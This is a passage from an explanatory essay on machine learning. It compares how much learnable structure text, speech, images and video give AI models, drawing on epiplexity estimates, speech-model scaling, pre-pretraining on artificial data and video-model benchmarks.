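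Silver and Sutton expect the data that agents generate for themselves to far exceed the human data that developers use today. This looks plausible, since OpenAI's agents produced 130 billion tokens on one problem, and about 190 efforts of that size would match LeCun's 25 trillion tokens of training text. Silver and Sutton also expect machines to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language. The Riemann proof might be an early sign of this. It consists of 17 million lines of code, and Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages. But Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify it enormously, and if that happens, its current length is weak evidence of how machines tend to reason.

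Sutton differs most clearly from Levine in predicting that systems that learn from experience will overtake those built on human knowledge. Researchers could test this by training two networks by trial and reward, one already pretrained on text and one starting from scratch, and then increasing the number of trials. Sutton should expect the head start from text to shrink and eventually become a handicap, as training on human games did in Go. Levine would probably expect it to remain large wherever people have already done a lot of thinking. The comparison is hard to run outside games, because the network without text might never earn a reward. A network making random moves in Go wins about half its games against another doing the same, but a network trying random steps in a proof will almost never prove the theorem.

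## How much learnable structure text, images and video contain

LeCun compared the data a child takes in with a training set by counting bytes, but a byte of static counts as much as a byte of speech. Information theory has two subtler measures. Shannon entropy is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs to record what a source produces, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a particular file. Both count unpredictable noise as information, so neither can rank datasets by how useful they are to a learner.

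Suppose someone replaced every colour value in the two-second clip of the falling glass with a random number. No code could shorten the resulting static on average, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the clip could reproduce it. By either measure, the static would contain about 58 million bits, which is the maximum for a clip of that size and more than the real footage contains. The sentence about the glass would contain at most about 312 bits.

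Both measures also assume unlimited computing power. A pseudorandom number generator turns a short seed into millions of digits. These score low on both measures because the seed and the generator describe them completely, yet they look like noise to any practical program that lacks the seed. Mathematics provides an example of the opposite error. In the blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, kothasuhas points out that a short program could list every theorem a proof-checker accepts by trying all possible texts in turn. The set of these theorems therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, though anyone who wanted to use them would have a lot to learn.

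Whether people add anything useful for a learner when they write depends on the learner's computing power. According to a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, no calculation on a set of measurements can increase the information they carry about the world. A report calculated from readings of a cliff can't contain more information about the cliff than the readings do, so a learner with the readings and unlimited computing power would never need the report. Real learners have limited computing power, and somebody who has already done the calculation can save them work.

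### Separating structure from noise

In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity to deal with such cases. Its definition starts from a two-part code. To send somebody a dataset, first send a program that predicts it, then send whatever the program fails to predict. A longer program is worthwhile only if it shortens the second message by more than its own extra length. The definition admits only programs that finish within a time limit T, and picks the one with the shortest total:

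P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

S_T(X) = |P*|  and  H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

X is the data, |P| is the program's length in bits, P(X) is the probability the program gives to the data, and E is an average over what the source might produce. S_T is the epiplexity, or learnable structure. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that a learner with that time limit can't predict. This invented example compares three programs that describe the same file.

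| Program | Length (bits) | Left unpredicted (bits) | Total (bits) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every bit as a coin toss | 50 | 10,000 | 10,050 | fast |
| Simulate the rule that produced the file | 1,500 | 4,000 | 5,500 | slow |
| Use a list of common patterns | 3,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | fast |

If the simulation can finish within T, it is the best option, and the file has an epiplexity of 1,500 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 4,000 bits. If the simulation takes longer than T, the list of patterns is best, and the file's epiplexity is 3,000 bits. Static has almost no epiplexity under either limit, because no program does better than the coin-toss program. A file that repeats "01" also has almost none, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly.

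More computing power lowers epiplexity in this example and in one artificial system that Finzi and colleagues found. For natural data, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure at any realistic budget.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. Counting a network's parameters could greatly overstate what it has learned, because a large network may have learned very little. Their simple estimate uses the loss instead:

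S ≈ Σₜ (loss at step t − final loss)

On a graph of the loss, S is the area between the curve and its final level. Suppose the loss on one dataset is 5, 4, 3 and 3 over four steps. The gaps are 2, 1, 0 and 0, so S is 3. On another dataset the loss is 9, 8.9, 8.9 and 8.9, so S is only 0.1. The second dataset has the higher total loss, 35.7 against 15, but the network learned thirty times as much from the first.

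The losses during training add up to the length of the code needed to send the data to someone who trains an identical network along the way. The finished network could have encoded the same data in fewer bits, and Finzi and colleagues use the difference to estimate how much the network learned, a step they acknowledge is a heuristic. Slow improvement also raises the estimate, so a badly tuned network could inflate it. To limit this, they look for the training settings that make the total code shortest.

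The more rigorous method trains a second network, the student, on examples generated by the first, the teacher, and adds up how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. It takes two to ten times as long as the simpler method. The simpler method typically gives an estimate several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

### Text, chess and small pictures

Finzi and colleagues applied the more rigorous method to three datasets: OpenWebText, a collection of web pages; chess games from the site Lichess; and CIFAR-5M, a collection of small pictures. They trained transformers of up to 160 million parameters on these datasets, with a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations for each dataset.

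One caption in the paper gives the amount of data as one billion tokens, but the main text and experimental details give five billion. The larger figure also fits the compute budget. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and testing takes two. A 160-million-parameter model therefore needs about 6.4 × 10^18 operations to train and test on five billion tokens each, compared with 1.3 × 10^18 for one billion each.

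The researchers fed text and chess to the networks one character at a time. They converted each 32 × 32 picture to greyscale and fed it in one pixel at a time, row by row. Each character or pixel was one token, so five billion tokens came to roughly a billion words or 4.9 million pictures.

Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random to these networks, mainly because nobody can predict the exact shade of each pixel. Structure was also only a tiny fraction of the total for text and chess.

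The result for pictures fits Levine's example of the camera at the window and LeCun's objection to predicting pixels equally well. Chess's second place is harder to interpret. A list of moves contains no explanation, but somebody thought about each move, so the result fits Byrnes's argument from imitation better than the argument from explanation. It also fits the idea that networks simply do better with symbols.

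### Extrapolating to a trillion tokens

To compare larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used existing scaling laws, one for language from 2022 and those of Henighan and colleagues for images and video. They estimated the epiplexity of a trillion tokens for a compute budget of 10^25 operations, about the amount used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B. They didn't have to train new models, but their estimates depend on the fitted curves holding far beyond the range of the original image and video experiments.

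Text again came first and pictures last. Recoding the pictures into learned symbols raised their score considerably. Video scored lower than pictures of the same resolution, probably because neighbouring frames are so similar.

For a dataset of D tokens, the simple estimate approaches a limit as computing power grows:

S∞ = [β / (1 − β)] × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

β is the data exponent of the scaling law, and D₀ is a fitted constant that sets the scale. The score is high when the loss falls slowly over a very large amount of data. The paper's fitted constants give these limits for a trillion tokens:

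| Data | β | D₀ (tokens) | Limit (billion nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.285 | 1.49 billion | 62 |
| Pictures, 32 × 32, each colour value a token | 0.399 | 1.95 million | 3.5 |
| Pictures as 16 × 16 learned symbols | 0.441 | 44 million | 9.5 |
| Pictures as 32 × 32 learned symbols | 0.560 | 163 million | 9.6 |
| Video as learned symbols | 0.718 | 179 million | 5.2 |

At 10^25 operations, text would already have reached about 55 billion of its 62 billion nats of structure. In the limit, structure makes up about 3% of the information in text and about 0.15% of the information in the raw pictures.

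Text's lead over raw pictures doesn't depend on counting in tokens, which are an arbitrary unit. A trillion text tokens take up about four trillion bytes. Matching that with four trillion colour values from raw pictures, at one byte each, would raise the pictures' score only to about 8 billion nats.

A larger collection of pictures could make up the difference, however. By the same formula, about 120 trillion colour values, or roughly 39 billion pictures of this size, would match a trillion text tokens. If the curve held that far, text would be the denser source of structure but not the only large one, which would fit the view that text is one kind of data among many.

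The constants for pictures may be unreliable. For raw pictures at three resolutions, β is 0.57, 0.82 and 0.40, with no steady trend. The constants also imply that more of a growing compute budget should go towards data when training on text than when training on raw pictures, whereas Tong and colleagues found that vision needs more data than text. A newer fit might therefore narrow the gap.

### What the score depends on

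The higher score for recoded pictures supports the view that text has no special status. Finzi and colleagues suggest that learned symbols let a model learn what a picture shows instead of its exact pixels. If so, the disadvantage of pictures comes partly from how researchers encode them, and better codes could reduce it without anyone describing the pictures in words.

Part of the gain comes from the unit, though, because a trillion tokens cover twelve times as many pictures with 16 × 16 learned symbols as with colour values. For an equal number of pictures, the formula gives about 2.4 billion nats for the 16 × 16 symbols, less than the 3.5 billion for raw pixels. The 32 × 32 symbols would still have more than raw pixels, at about 5.9 billion.

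The pictures were also grey and only 32 × 32 pixels, too small to show a readable page, a facial expression across a crowded room or most of the other things people learn by looking. Larger pictures would contain more structure, but also more unpredictable detail.

*Visual General Intelligence* (2026), a white paper, suggests that some visual abilities may require 1,000 or even 10,000 times as much computing and data processing as language pretraining before the right abstractions emerge. If this conjecture is right, comparing text and images at the same computing budget understates how much can be learned from images. The limit formula can't rule it out, because a smooth curve fitted to small models would miss a sudden improvement in larger ones.

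Epiplexity also depends on the learner. *TabMF* (2026), which estimates epiplexity for tables of data with a simple classifier, warns against treating the score as independent of the model and procedure. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A learner that has only the simulated prices can find a lot of structure in them, but the score can collapse if the learner also has the program's code. Similarly, someone who already understood light and perspective would have less to learn from a photograph.

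All the networks in the small experiment were transformers, a design developed for text. Finzi and colleagues expect the choice of design to have only a minor effect where the gap between datasets is large. If they are wrong, that would probably again support the view that text leads because its tools came first. The networks also learned only by predicting recordings and never acted, so the scores provide little evidence for or against Silver and Sutton's claim that machines learn best from the consequences of what they do.

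Finzi and colleagues emphasise that high epiplexity doesn't mean the structure is relevant to a particular task. A model watching the window could raise its score just as well by learning about ice particles in clouds as by learning about pedestrians. If Levine is right that writers pick out what people care about, epiplexity leaves out one of text's main advantages, and text's lead on exams or programming could be larger than the difference in scores. For catching a glass, the structure in video might be more useful than a larger amount of structure in text, as LeCun would expect.

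Epiplexity estimates how much a network learned from a dataset, not why there was so much to learn, so text's high score does not show that human processing caused it. Text also differs from pictures in using a small set of recurring symbols in a natural order, and the experiments changed all of these features at once. Cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow a fixed rule, can also produce data with high epiplexity, even though nobody has thought about or explained that data.

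### Whether epiplexity predicts transfer

Finzi and colleagues tested the link between epiplexity and transfer by presenting the same chess games in two orders. In one, the moves came before the final position, which a network can work out by following them. In the other, the position came first, and the network had to predict the moves that had led to it. The second order produced a higher loss and higher epiplexity.

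After further training, the networks that had seen the position first were much better at judging which side was ahead, but about equally good at chess puzzles. The games and the players' thinking were identical in both versions, so the order alone made the difference. A dataset that is harder to predict can evidently prepare a network better for some tasks.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues compared five sources of text in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (August 2026): scientific papers from arXiv, code from GitHub, general web pages, medical papers from PubMed, and Wikipedia. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 15 billion tokens from each. Models trained on sources with higher epiplexity tended to score better on average across seven tests they had not been trained for, with a correlation of 0.88. With only five sources,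 this is suggestive at best (p = 0.05).

They then used epiplexity to choose training data. Their method repeatedly predicts which source will add the most epiplexity and draws more text from it. The table shows average accuracy on ten tests for this method and for ADO, an earlier method that favours sources on which the model's loss is falling quickly.

| Model size | No selection | ADO | Selection by epiplexity |
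|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The gains over ADO are small. Finzi and colleagues had found that ADO raised epiplexity though it wasn't designed to, so the two methods may be doing much the same thing. Su and colleagues' selection method and text generator both use a rough stand-in for epiplexity, because the final loss isn't known until training ends.

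Su and colleagues rewarded the generator, a language model, for writing text from which a second model, GPT-2, could learn more structure. GPT-2's average score on a set of language tests rose from 73.9 to 76.7. Text from an unrewarded generator also raised it, to 76.0, so most of the gain did not come from the epiplexity reward. When both models started from random weights, the method brought essentially no improvement. This may lend some support to Levine's view, since the generated text helped only a model that had already learned from people's writing.

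*PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, October 2026) reported a larger comparison using data that contained no human text. The data came from 26 programs that generated sequences of letters, digits, brackets and other symbols, and an automatic check rejected English words. A language model had written most of the programs, so people's writing still had an indirect influence. For each program, Gu, Payani and Ellis trained a new network of only 0.69 million parameters on 40,000 sequences and estimated the epiplexity from its loss. They also measured how well networks predicted Wikipedia articles after training first on a program's output and then briefly on other articles.

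Programs with more epiplexity tended to prepare networks better. The rank correlation between epiplexity and perplexity on the articles was −0.64, where −1 would mean that more epiplexity always went with lower perplexity. The final loss on the generated sequences barely predicted perplexity, with a correlation of only −0.08. This supports Finzi and colleagues' reason for separating structure from noise, and suggests that some of the structure that helps with human text can come from other sources.

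Epiplexity was worse at ranking similar programs. Gu and colleagues produced some of these by having the language model revise a program over ten rounds. In two of the three searches aimed at the Wikipedia articles, the version kept after the sixth program had higher epiplexity than the final version, even though the final versions gave slightly lower perplexity on average. Text and pictures differ far more than two versions of one program, but neither follow-up study included pictures.

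## Whether the human content or the discrete form of text matters

Text differs from video in that people wrote it and it is a sequence of discrete symbols from a fixed set. Finzi and colleagues changed both features together in their comparisons, but other kinds of data have only one of them, and experiments on those data help separate their effects.

| | Discrete symbols | Continuous signal |
|---|---|---|
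| People composed it | Text: broad abilities. Piano music in notation: a head start on learning text | Speech: natural voices but weak coherence. Pictures of pages: nearly as good as text in one small test |
| Nobody composed it | Cellular automata and random brackets: a head start on learning text, but no facts. Proteins: very little help | Footage from a camera at a window: no comparable breadth so far |

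The boundaries are a little blurred, because a person has to program an automaton, and software often turns speech into discrete codes before a model learns from it.

### Learning language from speech

A recorded lecture contains the same thinking as its transcript. If the thinking were all that mattered, a model should learn roughly as much from the recording as from the transcript.

Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, trained more than 50 models on up to 160,000 hours of English speech. Software first converted each second of sound into 25 tokens, drawn from a set of 500 codes made by grouping similar sounds. The tests measured how often a model assigned the higher probability to the correct one of two sentences or story endings, so guessing would score 50%.

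| Test | Best speech model | Largest text model | Extra computing for speech to match a tenfold increase for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentence | 61.3% | 80.0% | about 1,400-fold |
| Right ending or one from another story | 78.0% | 97.5% | about 36-fold |
| Right ending or a plausible wrong one | 56.7% | 76.2% | about 500-fold |

The last column comes from fitted curves in which the score grows as computing power raised to an exponent γ. For grammar, γ was 0.066 for text and 0.021 for speech. Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies a text model's score by about 1.16, while a speech model needs about 1,400 times the computing power (10^(0.066/0.021)) for the same improvement. Cuervo and Marxer describe speech as scaling up to three orders of magnitude more slowly than text. Because this is a difference in rates, the gap would widen as models grew.

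The estimate could be wrong in either direction. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier study used the same training settings at every budget, which may have held back its speech models. Cuervo and Marxer think their figures are optimistic for speech, partly because scores eventually level off.

The text models had also trained on far more language. Ramapuram and colleagues estimate that the words in a second of conversation come to about four text tokens. At that rate, 160,000 hours is equivalent to 2.3 billion text tokens, less than 1% of the text models' 300 billion.

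Ramapuram and colleagues, at Apple, trained a much larger speech model, with 16 billion parameters, on tens of millions of hours of conversation. Ten million hours of non-stop talk would come to about 144 billion text tokens, so the training data probably contained the equivalent of hundreds of billions. The model can generate emotional conversations between several speakers in several languages, but its output still tends to lose coherence over time. The researchers conclude that making speech-only models larger is impractical without a new method, a new way of representing speech, or adding text. In October 2026, *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* still described speech-only models as limited on tasks that depend on what the words mean.

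Conversation contains less concentrated knowledge than an encyclopedia, as Ramapuram and colleagues note, so some of the remaining gap may come from content. Their model predicted the continuous frequencies of the sound, 80 times a second, without converting them into tokens. Its performance improved with scale much like that of token-based speech models, so cutting speech into machine-made symbols evidently doesn't give it the advantages of text.

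### The same recordings with and without a transcript

Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, held the content fixed. They trained small models on about 10,000 hours of speech from each of three sources. One model learned only from the sound, one only from transcripts, and one from both, predicting the text slightly ahead of the speech. To compare them, they transcribed the models' speech and used a larger language model to estimate how probable the words were.

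Adding the transcript made the speech much more coherent and closed much of the gap between a small model and a far larger speech-only one. It barely changed the statistics of short sequences of speech sounds, which suggests that the speech-only model had already learned the sound patterns of English. The model with a transcript was slightly worse at preserving the speaker's voice.

A transcript adds no thinking to what is in the recording, so the gain must come from its form. However, all three models began as the same pretrained text model, and the transcript may have helped partly by making it easier for the speech model to use what it had already learned from text.

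Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Speech Language Models Fail to Generate Semantically Coherent Outputs?*, turned text into speech in stages to find which changes make language models perform worse. They replaced spelling with symbols for speech sounds, then repeated each symbol for as long as the sound would last, and finally used tokens computed from real recordings. Switching to sound symbols did little harm. Longer sequences hurt grammar and meaning more, and variation in voice, accent and delivery did the most damage, especially to learning individual words.

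Every stage of this experiment used discrete tokens, so a loss of discreteness can't explain the decline. Speech is less consistent than spelling. The word "glass" has the same five letters whoever types it, but every speaker pronounces it a little differently, so a model trained on speech has to learn that these sounds are all the same word before it can learn much about glasses.

Shorter sequences don't solve the problem by themselves. Cuervo and Marxer shortened their data by 42% by merging common combinations of speech tokens, but the models' language skills improved more slowly with computing power than without the merging. They had no explanation for this.

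As with Levine's camera at the window, a model that has to predict every detail of a voice can use its capacity on things that matter little, such as pitch and breathing. The inventors of writing systems removed most of this detail by recording which words people said and little about how they said them. So the form of text also partly reflects human choices about what matters, although people made those choices once for the whole language rather than for each sentence.

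### Text as pictures of pages

An image of printed text has no ready-made tokens, but each letter still looks nearly the same every time it appears. In *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022), Rust and colleagues turned English text into images and trained a model to fill in hidden patches. Compared with BERT, which had learned from the same text as tokens, the pixel model did slightly worse on languages written in the Latin alphabet and much better on scripts that neither model had seen in training. So when the letters were consistent, giving up tokens reduced performance only slightly, at least for a small model on tests of grammar and meaning.

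*DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) compressed text by storing it as images. Its system recovered about 97% of a page's text when each image token replaced up to ten text tokens, and about 60% when each replaced twenty. Images can therefore store text efficiently, but the language model that read them had already learned from ordinary text, so it's still unclear whether a model could get its knowledge of the world from page images alone.

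### Symbols that nobody composed

Researchers have also tested discrete data without human content. They usually train a model briefly on artificial sequences before its ordinary training on text, a stage they call pre-pretraining. In an early example, *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, Ri and Tsuruoka (2022) found that a network learned something useful for natural language from an invented language with nested structure.

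*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one later. Matching the brackets resembles connecting the words in a sentence such as "The glass that the cat knocked over broke", where "broke" belongs with "glass". The most useful strings let different kinds of bracket cross, as in "([)]".

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of simple programs, including ones that sort a list, combine two lists or remove duplicates. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used grids of 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states each. A small network with random weights determined how each cell changed in response to its neighbours. Every sequence followed a different rule, so the language model had to infer the rule from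 the earlier grids.

| Study | Artificial tokens | Later training on text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, brackets | about 30 million | 1.6 billion tokens, 1 billion parameters | same loss with 33% fewer tokens |
| Jiang and colleagues, operations on lists | 2.1 million | 655 million tokens, small model | same loss with about 45% less text |
| Lee and colleagues, automata | 164 million | 98 billion tokens, 3 billion parameters | about 6% lower perplexity, reached the old level 1.6 times as fast |

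In the first study, each bracket token replaced about 17 text tokens, and in the second, each artificial token replaced about 140. But Hu and colleagues found that too much training on brackets made a model worse at learning English.

Lee and colleagues also tried ordinary text as the first stage. A model trained first on 164 million automaton tokens ended with perplexity about 5% lower than one trained first on 1.6 billion tokens of text. They suggest that models learn shallow word patterns from text at first, whereas they have to infer a rule from automaton data. They hypothesise that text is good training data because of its structure rather than its meaning.

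This goes further than the evidence. All of these models later learned from a great deal of human text, and the artificial data only gave them a head start. A 6% fall in perplexity lowers the loss by about 0.06. By comparison, guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, and Tong and colleagues' small text model had a loss of about 2.6. Much of that drop is easy to achieve because common words are easy to predict, but these models still learned nearly everything from text.

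### What artificial data can teach

Training on the output of different programs improves different skills. Jiang and colleagues gave small networks a list of 30 labelled items and asked for one of them. Training first on nested brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. Training first on the output of a cellular automaton helped more with adding numbers written backwards, raising accuracy from 76% to 91%. Shuffling the artificial sequences removed the benefit, and so did shuffling the trained network's weights within each layer. The benefit therefore came from something specific the networks had learned, not just from starting with weights of a convenient size.

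Some of what models learn from automata is how to copy. Language models often contain components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. After training on automata, Lee and colleagues' models had 22 times as many components that could do the matching step as networks with random weights. But training on sequences that only repeated themselves, such as "123123", did not help Hu and colleagues' models learn English, so practice at copying isn't enough by itself.

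Hu and colleagues also checked whether a model keeps using what it learned from brackets. After training the model on English, they kept only the half of its attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) that had mattered most for brackets. The model predicted English better with those heads than with a random half.

The structure can emerge from rules that do not specify it. In Conway's Game of Life, an automaton, a few rules about neighbouring cells produce shapes that travel and collide. Finzi and colleagues argue that a learner without the computing power to simulate every cell can still learn how these shapes behave, which helps to explain why automata can have high epiplexity.

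But a model cannot learn facts or concepts, like glass being brittle or Paris being in France, from strings of brackets. Lee, Jiang and their colleagues even discarded the representations their models had learned for individual artificial symbols, because those symbols corresponded to no words. The models therefore started training on language with useful habits but without having learned any words.

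### Grammars, music and proteins

*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026) compared several sources of initial training data under the same conditions. Small models first trained on sentences from artificial grammars, cellular automata, piano music in notation, protein sequences or random numbers, then on English, Dutch and Chinese. Music, the grammars and the simpler automata worked best. Models trained first on the best sources needed about 60% as many tokens in total to reach the same loss as a model without this first stage.

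Music and the artificial grammars gave almost identical results, although people composed the music and a program generated the sentences. The grammar came from an analysis of real English, however, so it had some human influence too. Protein sequences, which are discrete but not written by anyone, helped about as little as random numbers. Discrete symbols are evidently not enough if the network can't find the structure in them.

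The lower loss hardly improved results on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge. Training on automata first raised the average score by 0.4 percentage points without further training on the tests and by 0.7 with it, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. Training on English Wikipedia first raised the average by 1.2 and 1.3 points, respectively. It also lowered the loss much more than any other source did, even though two of the three languages the models trained on next weren't English.

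This conflicts with Lee and colleagues' finding that automata prepare a model better than text does. The most likely reason is the difference in how much text the models were trained on afterwards. Veitsman and colleagues had only about 350 million tokens across the three languages, so an encyclopedia added many words and facts that their models would otherwise have missed. Lee and colleagues' models were later trained on billions of tokens, which made a little extra text at the start largely redundant. Their models improved modestly on some reasoning tests. On school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

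The benefit also depends on the model. Gu and colleagues tried the generators from Jiang and colleagues' study on their own tiny networks, which did worse on three of four datasets than networks given no artificial data. Gu and colleagues' own best programs stayed ahead of other artificial data, but the lead shrank from 0.78 to 1.55 points of perplexity after 2,000 steps of training on real text to only 0.06 to 0.14 points after 20,000.

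### Simpler, rewritten and textbook-style text

If human content matters, the way people present it might matter too. In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque (2025) had a language model simplify two billion tokens of educational web pages, one paragraph at a time. They then trained models of 28 to 500 million parameters on either the original or the simplified version.

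Models trained on the simple version and models trained on the original did about equally well after further training on seven language tasks. Without this further training, those trained on the simple version were better at grammar, while those trained on the original were better at world knowledge and at keeping track of things in a story. The smallest models also did better when predicting simple text.

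Simplifying the text changed some of its content, which may explain the difference in world knowledge. In one example, the simplified version leaves out that the writer was sitting in an office and attributes offensive comments to "someone" instead of a man. A model needs such details to learn where things happen and who did what. The simplified corpus was also about 15% shorter, so its models had less training.

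Rewriting can help more when the original is poor. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had a language model restate noisy web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. Training on a mixture of original and rewritten pages reached the same performance about three times as fast. They attribute the speedup partly to higher quality and partly to a style closer to that of the tests, so the result is weak evidence that clearer explanations teach a model more.

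*Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), by Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft, tested the effect of explanation more directly, using computer code. A 350-million-parameter model solved about 12% of a set of programming problems after training on ordinary code. When the researchers kept only the code that looked useful to a student, it solved about 18% after fewer than half as many training steps. Adding textbooks written by GPT-3.5 raised this to about 20%.

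The filtering result is the best evidence here that more explanation per token helps, because filtering added no new text. The synthetic textbooks helped little in comparison, and they also passed on some information from GPT-3.5. For the larger model in the same study, the biggest single improvement, from 29% to 51%, came from a small set of exercises with solutions, so practice on problems like those in the test may have mattered more than explanation. Writing out the reasoning that an author left unstated would add explanation more directly.

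### How much each factor explains

Nobody has varied form and content together in models large enough to have broad abilities, so any estimate of how much each contributes is rough. Form seems to explain most of text's advantage over speech, since a transcript adds no ideas to a recording and still helps a great deal. The consistency and compactness of text appear to matter more than its discreteness. Human content explains nearly all of what a language model knows about the world, because the artificial data supplied none of that knowledge.

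The human content of text and its discrete form probably multiply each other's effects. The content determines what a model can learn, and a consistent form determines how easily it can learn it. Human thinking alone does not easily explain why speech, which is full of it, has been such a poor substitute for text, and convenient symbols alone do not easily explain why training on brackets and automata has produced only a head start.

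The speech results also weaken the argument that video's progress has been slow because video lacks human thought. Video has the same inconsistency as speech, but much more of it, so a code that gives the same object the same symbol each time may be part of the solution.

Training a large model on web pages read aloud in a single synthetic voice would help settle the question, because it would keep the content of the text while removing most of the variation between speakers. At four tokens a second, a trillion tokens would take about 70 million hours to read aloud, which is not much more speech than Apple has already used.

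## Why training on images and video has produced weaker general abilities

Footage varies even more than speech, but researchers have trained models on pictures and video, often with methods much like those used for text, so we can compare the results with those from text.

### Models that learned only from pictures

OpenAI's Image GPT (2020) was the closest visual counterpart to an early language model. Mark Chen and colleagues used GPT-2's design, shrank photographs to at most 64 × 64 pixels, and trained the model to predict them one pixel at a time. Given the top half of a picture, it could fill in a plausible bottom half. A simple classifier using its internal representations could sort photographs into 1,000 categories with 72% accuracy.

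Image GPT's results were impressive for a model trained without labels, but OpenAI estimated that one version took about 2,500 GPU-days to train, while a method that didn't predict pixels reached similar accuracy in about 70. GPT-3, from the same year, could translate and answer questions after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Image GPT could only continue pictures, and any other task required training an extra component.

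In 2023, Yutong Bai and colleagues built the Large Vision Model, which people could prompt with pictures alone. It had three billion parameters and learned from 420 billion image tokens, with no text. A user could show it several photographs, each followed by a drawing of its outlines, and then a new photograph, and the model would draw the outlines. However, its abilities remained visual. Many of its training sequences paired pictures with annotations, such as maps that gave each object its own colour. People, or programs trained on people's labels, had made many of these annotations, so even without text the model learned from processed data.

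### What video generators can do now

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* tested Google's Veo 3 on 62 tasks, giving it a starting picture and a written instruction for each, and measured seven tasks more carefully. Given ten attempts, Veo 3 solved 78% of 5 × 5 mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced five months earlier. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at finding the edges of objects, which it had not been trained to do, while the best specialised program scored 0.90. It could complete visual analogies that involved a change of colour or size, but it did worse than guessing when the change was a rotation or reflection.

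Scores depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. On a task about completing symmetrical patterns, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 to 64 percentage points, so the video model may be more capable than its scores suggest. But Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before the video model receives it, and the researchers acknowledge that the language model probably solved some tasks, such as Sudoku. For mazes, robot navigation and symmetry, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably find the answer from the picture alone.

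Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning and were less impressed. Veo 3 could follow a short path with few branches, but on longer paths it took wrong turns or jumped between places. When asked to move a printer, it sometimes generated a new one instead of picking up the one in the scene. Guo and colleagues concluded that video models were not yet reliable reasoners on their own but might help a separate reasoning model.

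Newer models have improved but remain unreliable. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video models on 27 tasks, such as untying a knot or finding a way through a maze. The score multiplies progress towards the goal by how well the video obeys the rules, so a model gains little by breaking the rules or leaving the scene unchanged. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Organising objects | Changes over time | Puzzles | Handling objects | Overall |
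|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 60.8 | 45.3 | 44.6 | 56.0 | 51.0 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 41.6 | 40.3 | 50.6 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Kling 3.0 | 52.9 | 36.5 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| Veo 3.1 | 45.9 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 42.5 | 32.0 |
| Wan 2.2 | 21.4 | 30.2 | 10.4 | 24.4 | 21.6 |

The researchers kept only tasks that at least one model had solved in a trial and at least one had failed, so the overall scores don't estimate how much of vision these models have mastered. They also relied on a language model that can interpret images to mark the results. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *VBVR-Pro* that such judges often miscount objects, miss small details and misunderstand the rules of a task.

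Some of the failures may come from how the models generate video. Most start with noise covering the whole clip and remove it in steps, so they settle roughly what happens in every frame at about the same time. He and colleagues found that the later steps mainly refined this early guess and rarely corrected mistakes. A language model writes one token at a time and can respond to what it has already written. *ViDecide* (2026) made video models work more like this by generating each frame from the earlier ones. After training, one such model solved 77.9% of puzzles from the game Flow Free, in which players join dots of the same colour.

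More training on visual problems also helps, but the gains are limited. Xu and colleagues wrote programs that generate 300 kinds of visual problem and trained models on 250 of them. The models improved on seven outside tests, often by more than 20 percentage points, but one of them solved only 7.7% of the multi-step problems in *ViDecide*.

These results suggest that better methods could make video models much more capable at visual tasks. They don't show that video alone would be enough, since these models also depend on captions and written instructions. Even a video model that solved every task in these tests would have a much narrower range than a language model, whose range includes law, programming and history.

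### Whether video models learn physical laws

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simple simulations of moving and colliding shapes to test whether a model can learn how objects move from many examples. The simulations followed exact laws, so the researchers could measure each error in speed.

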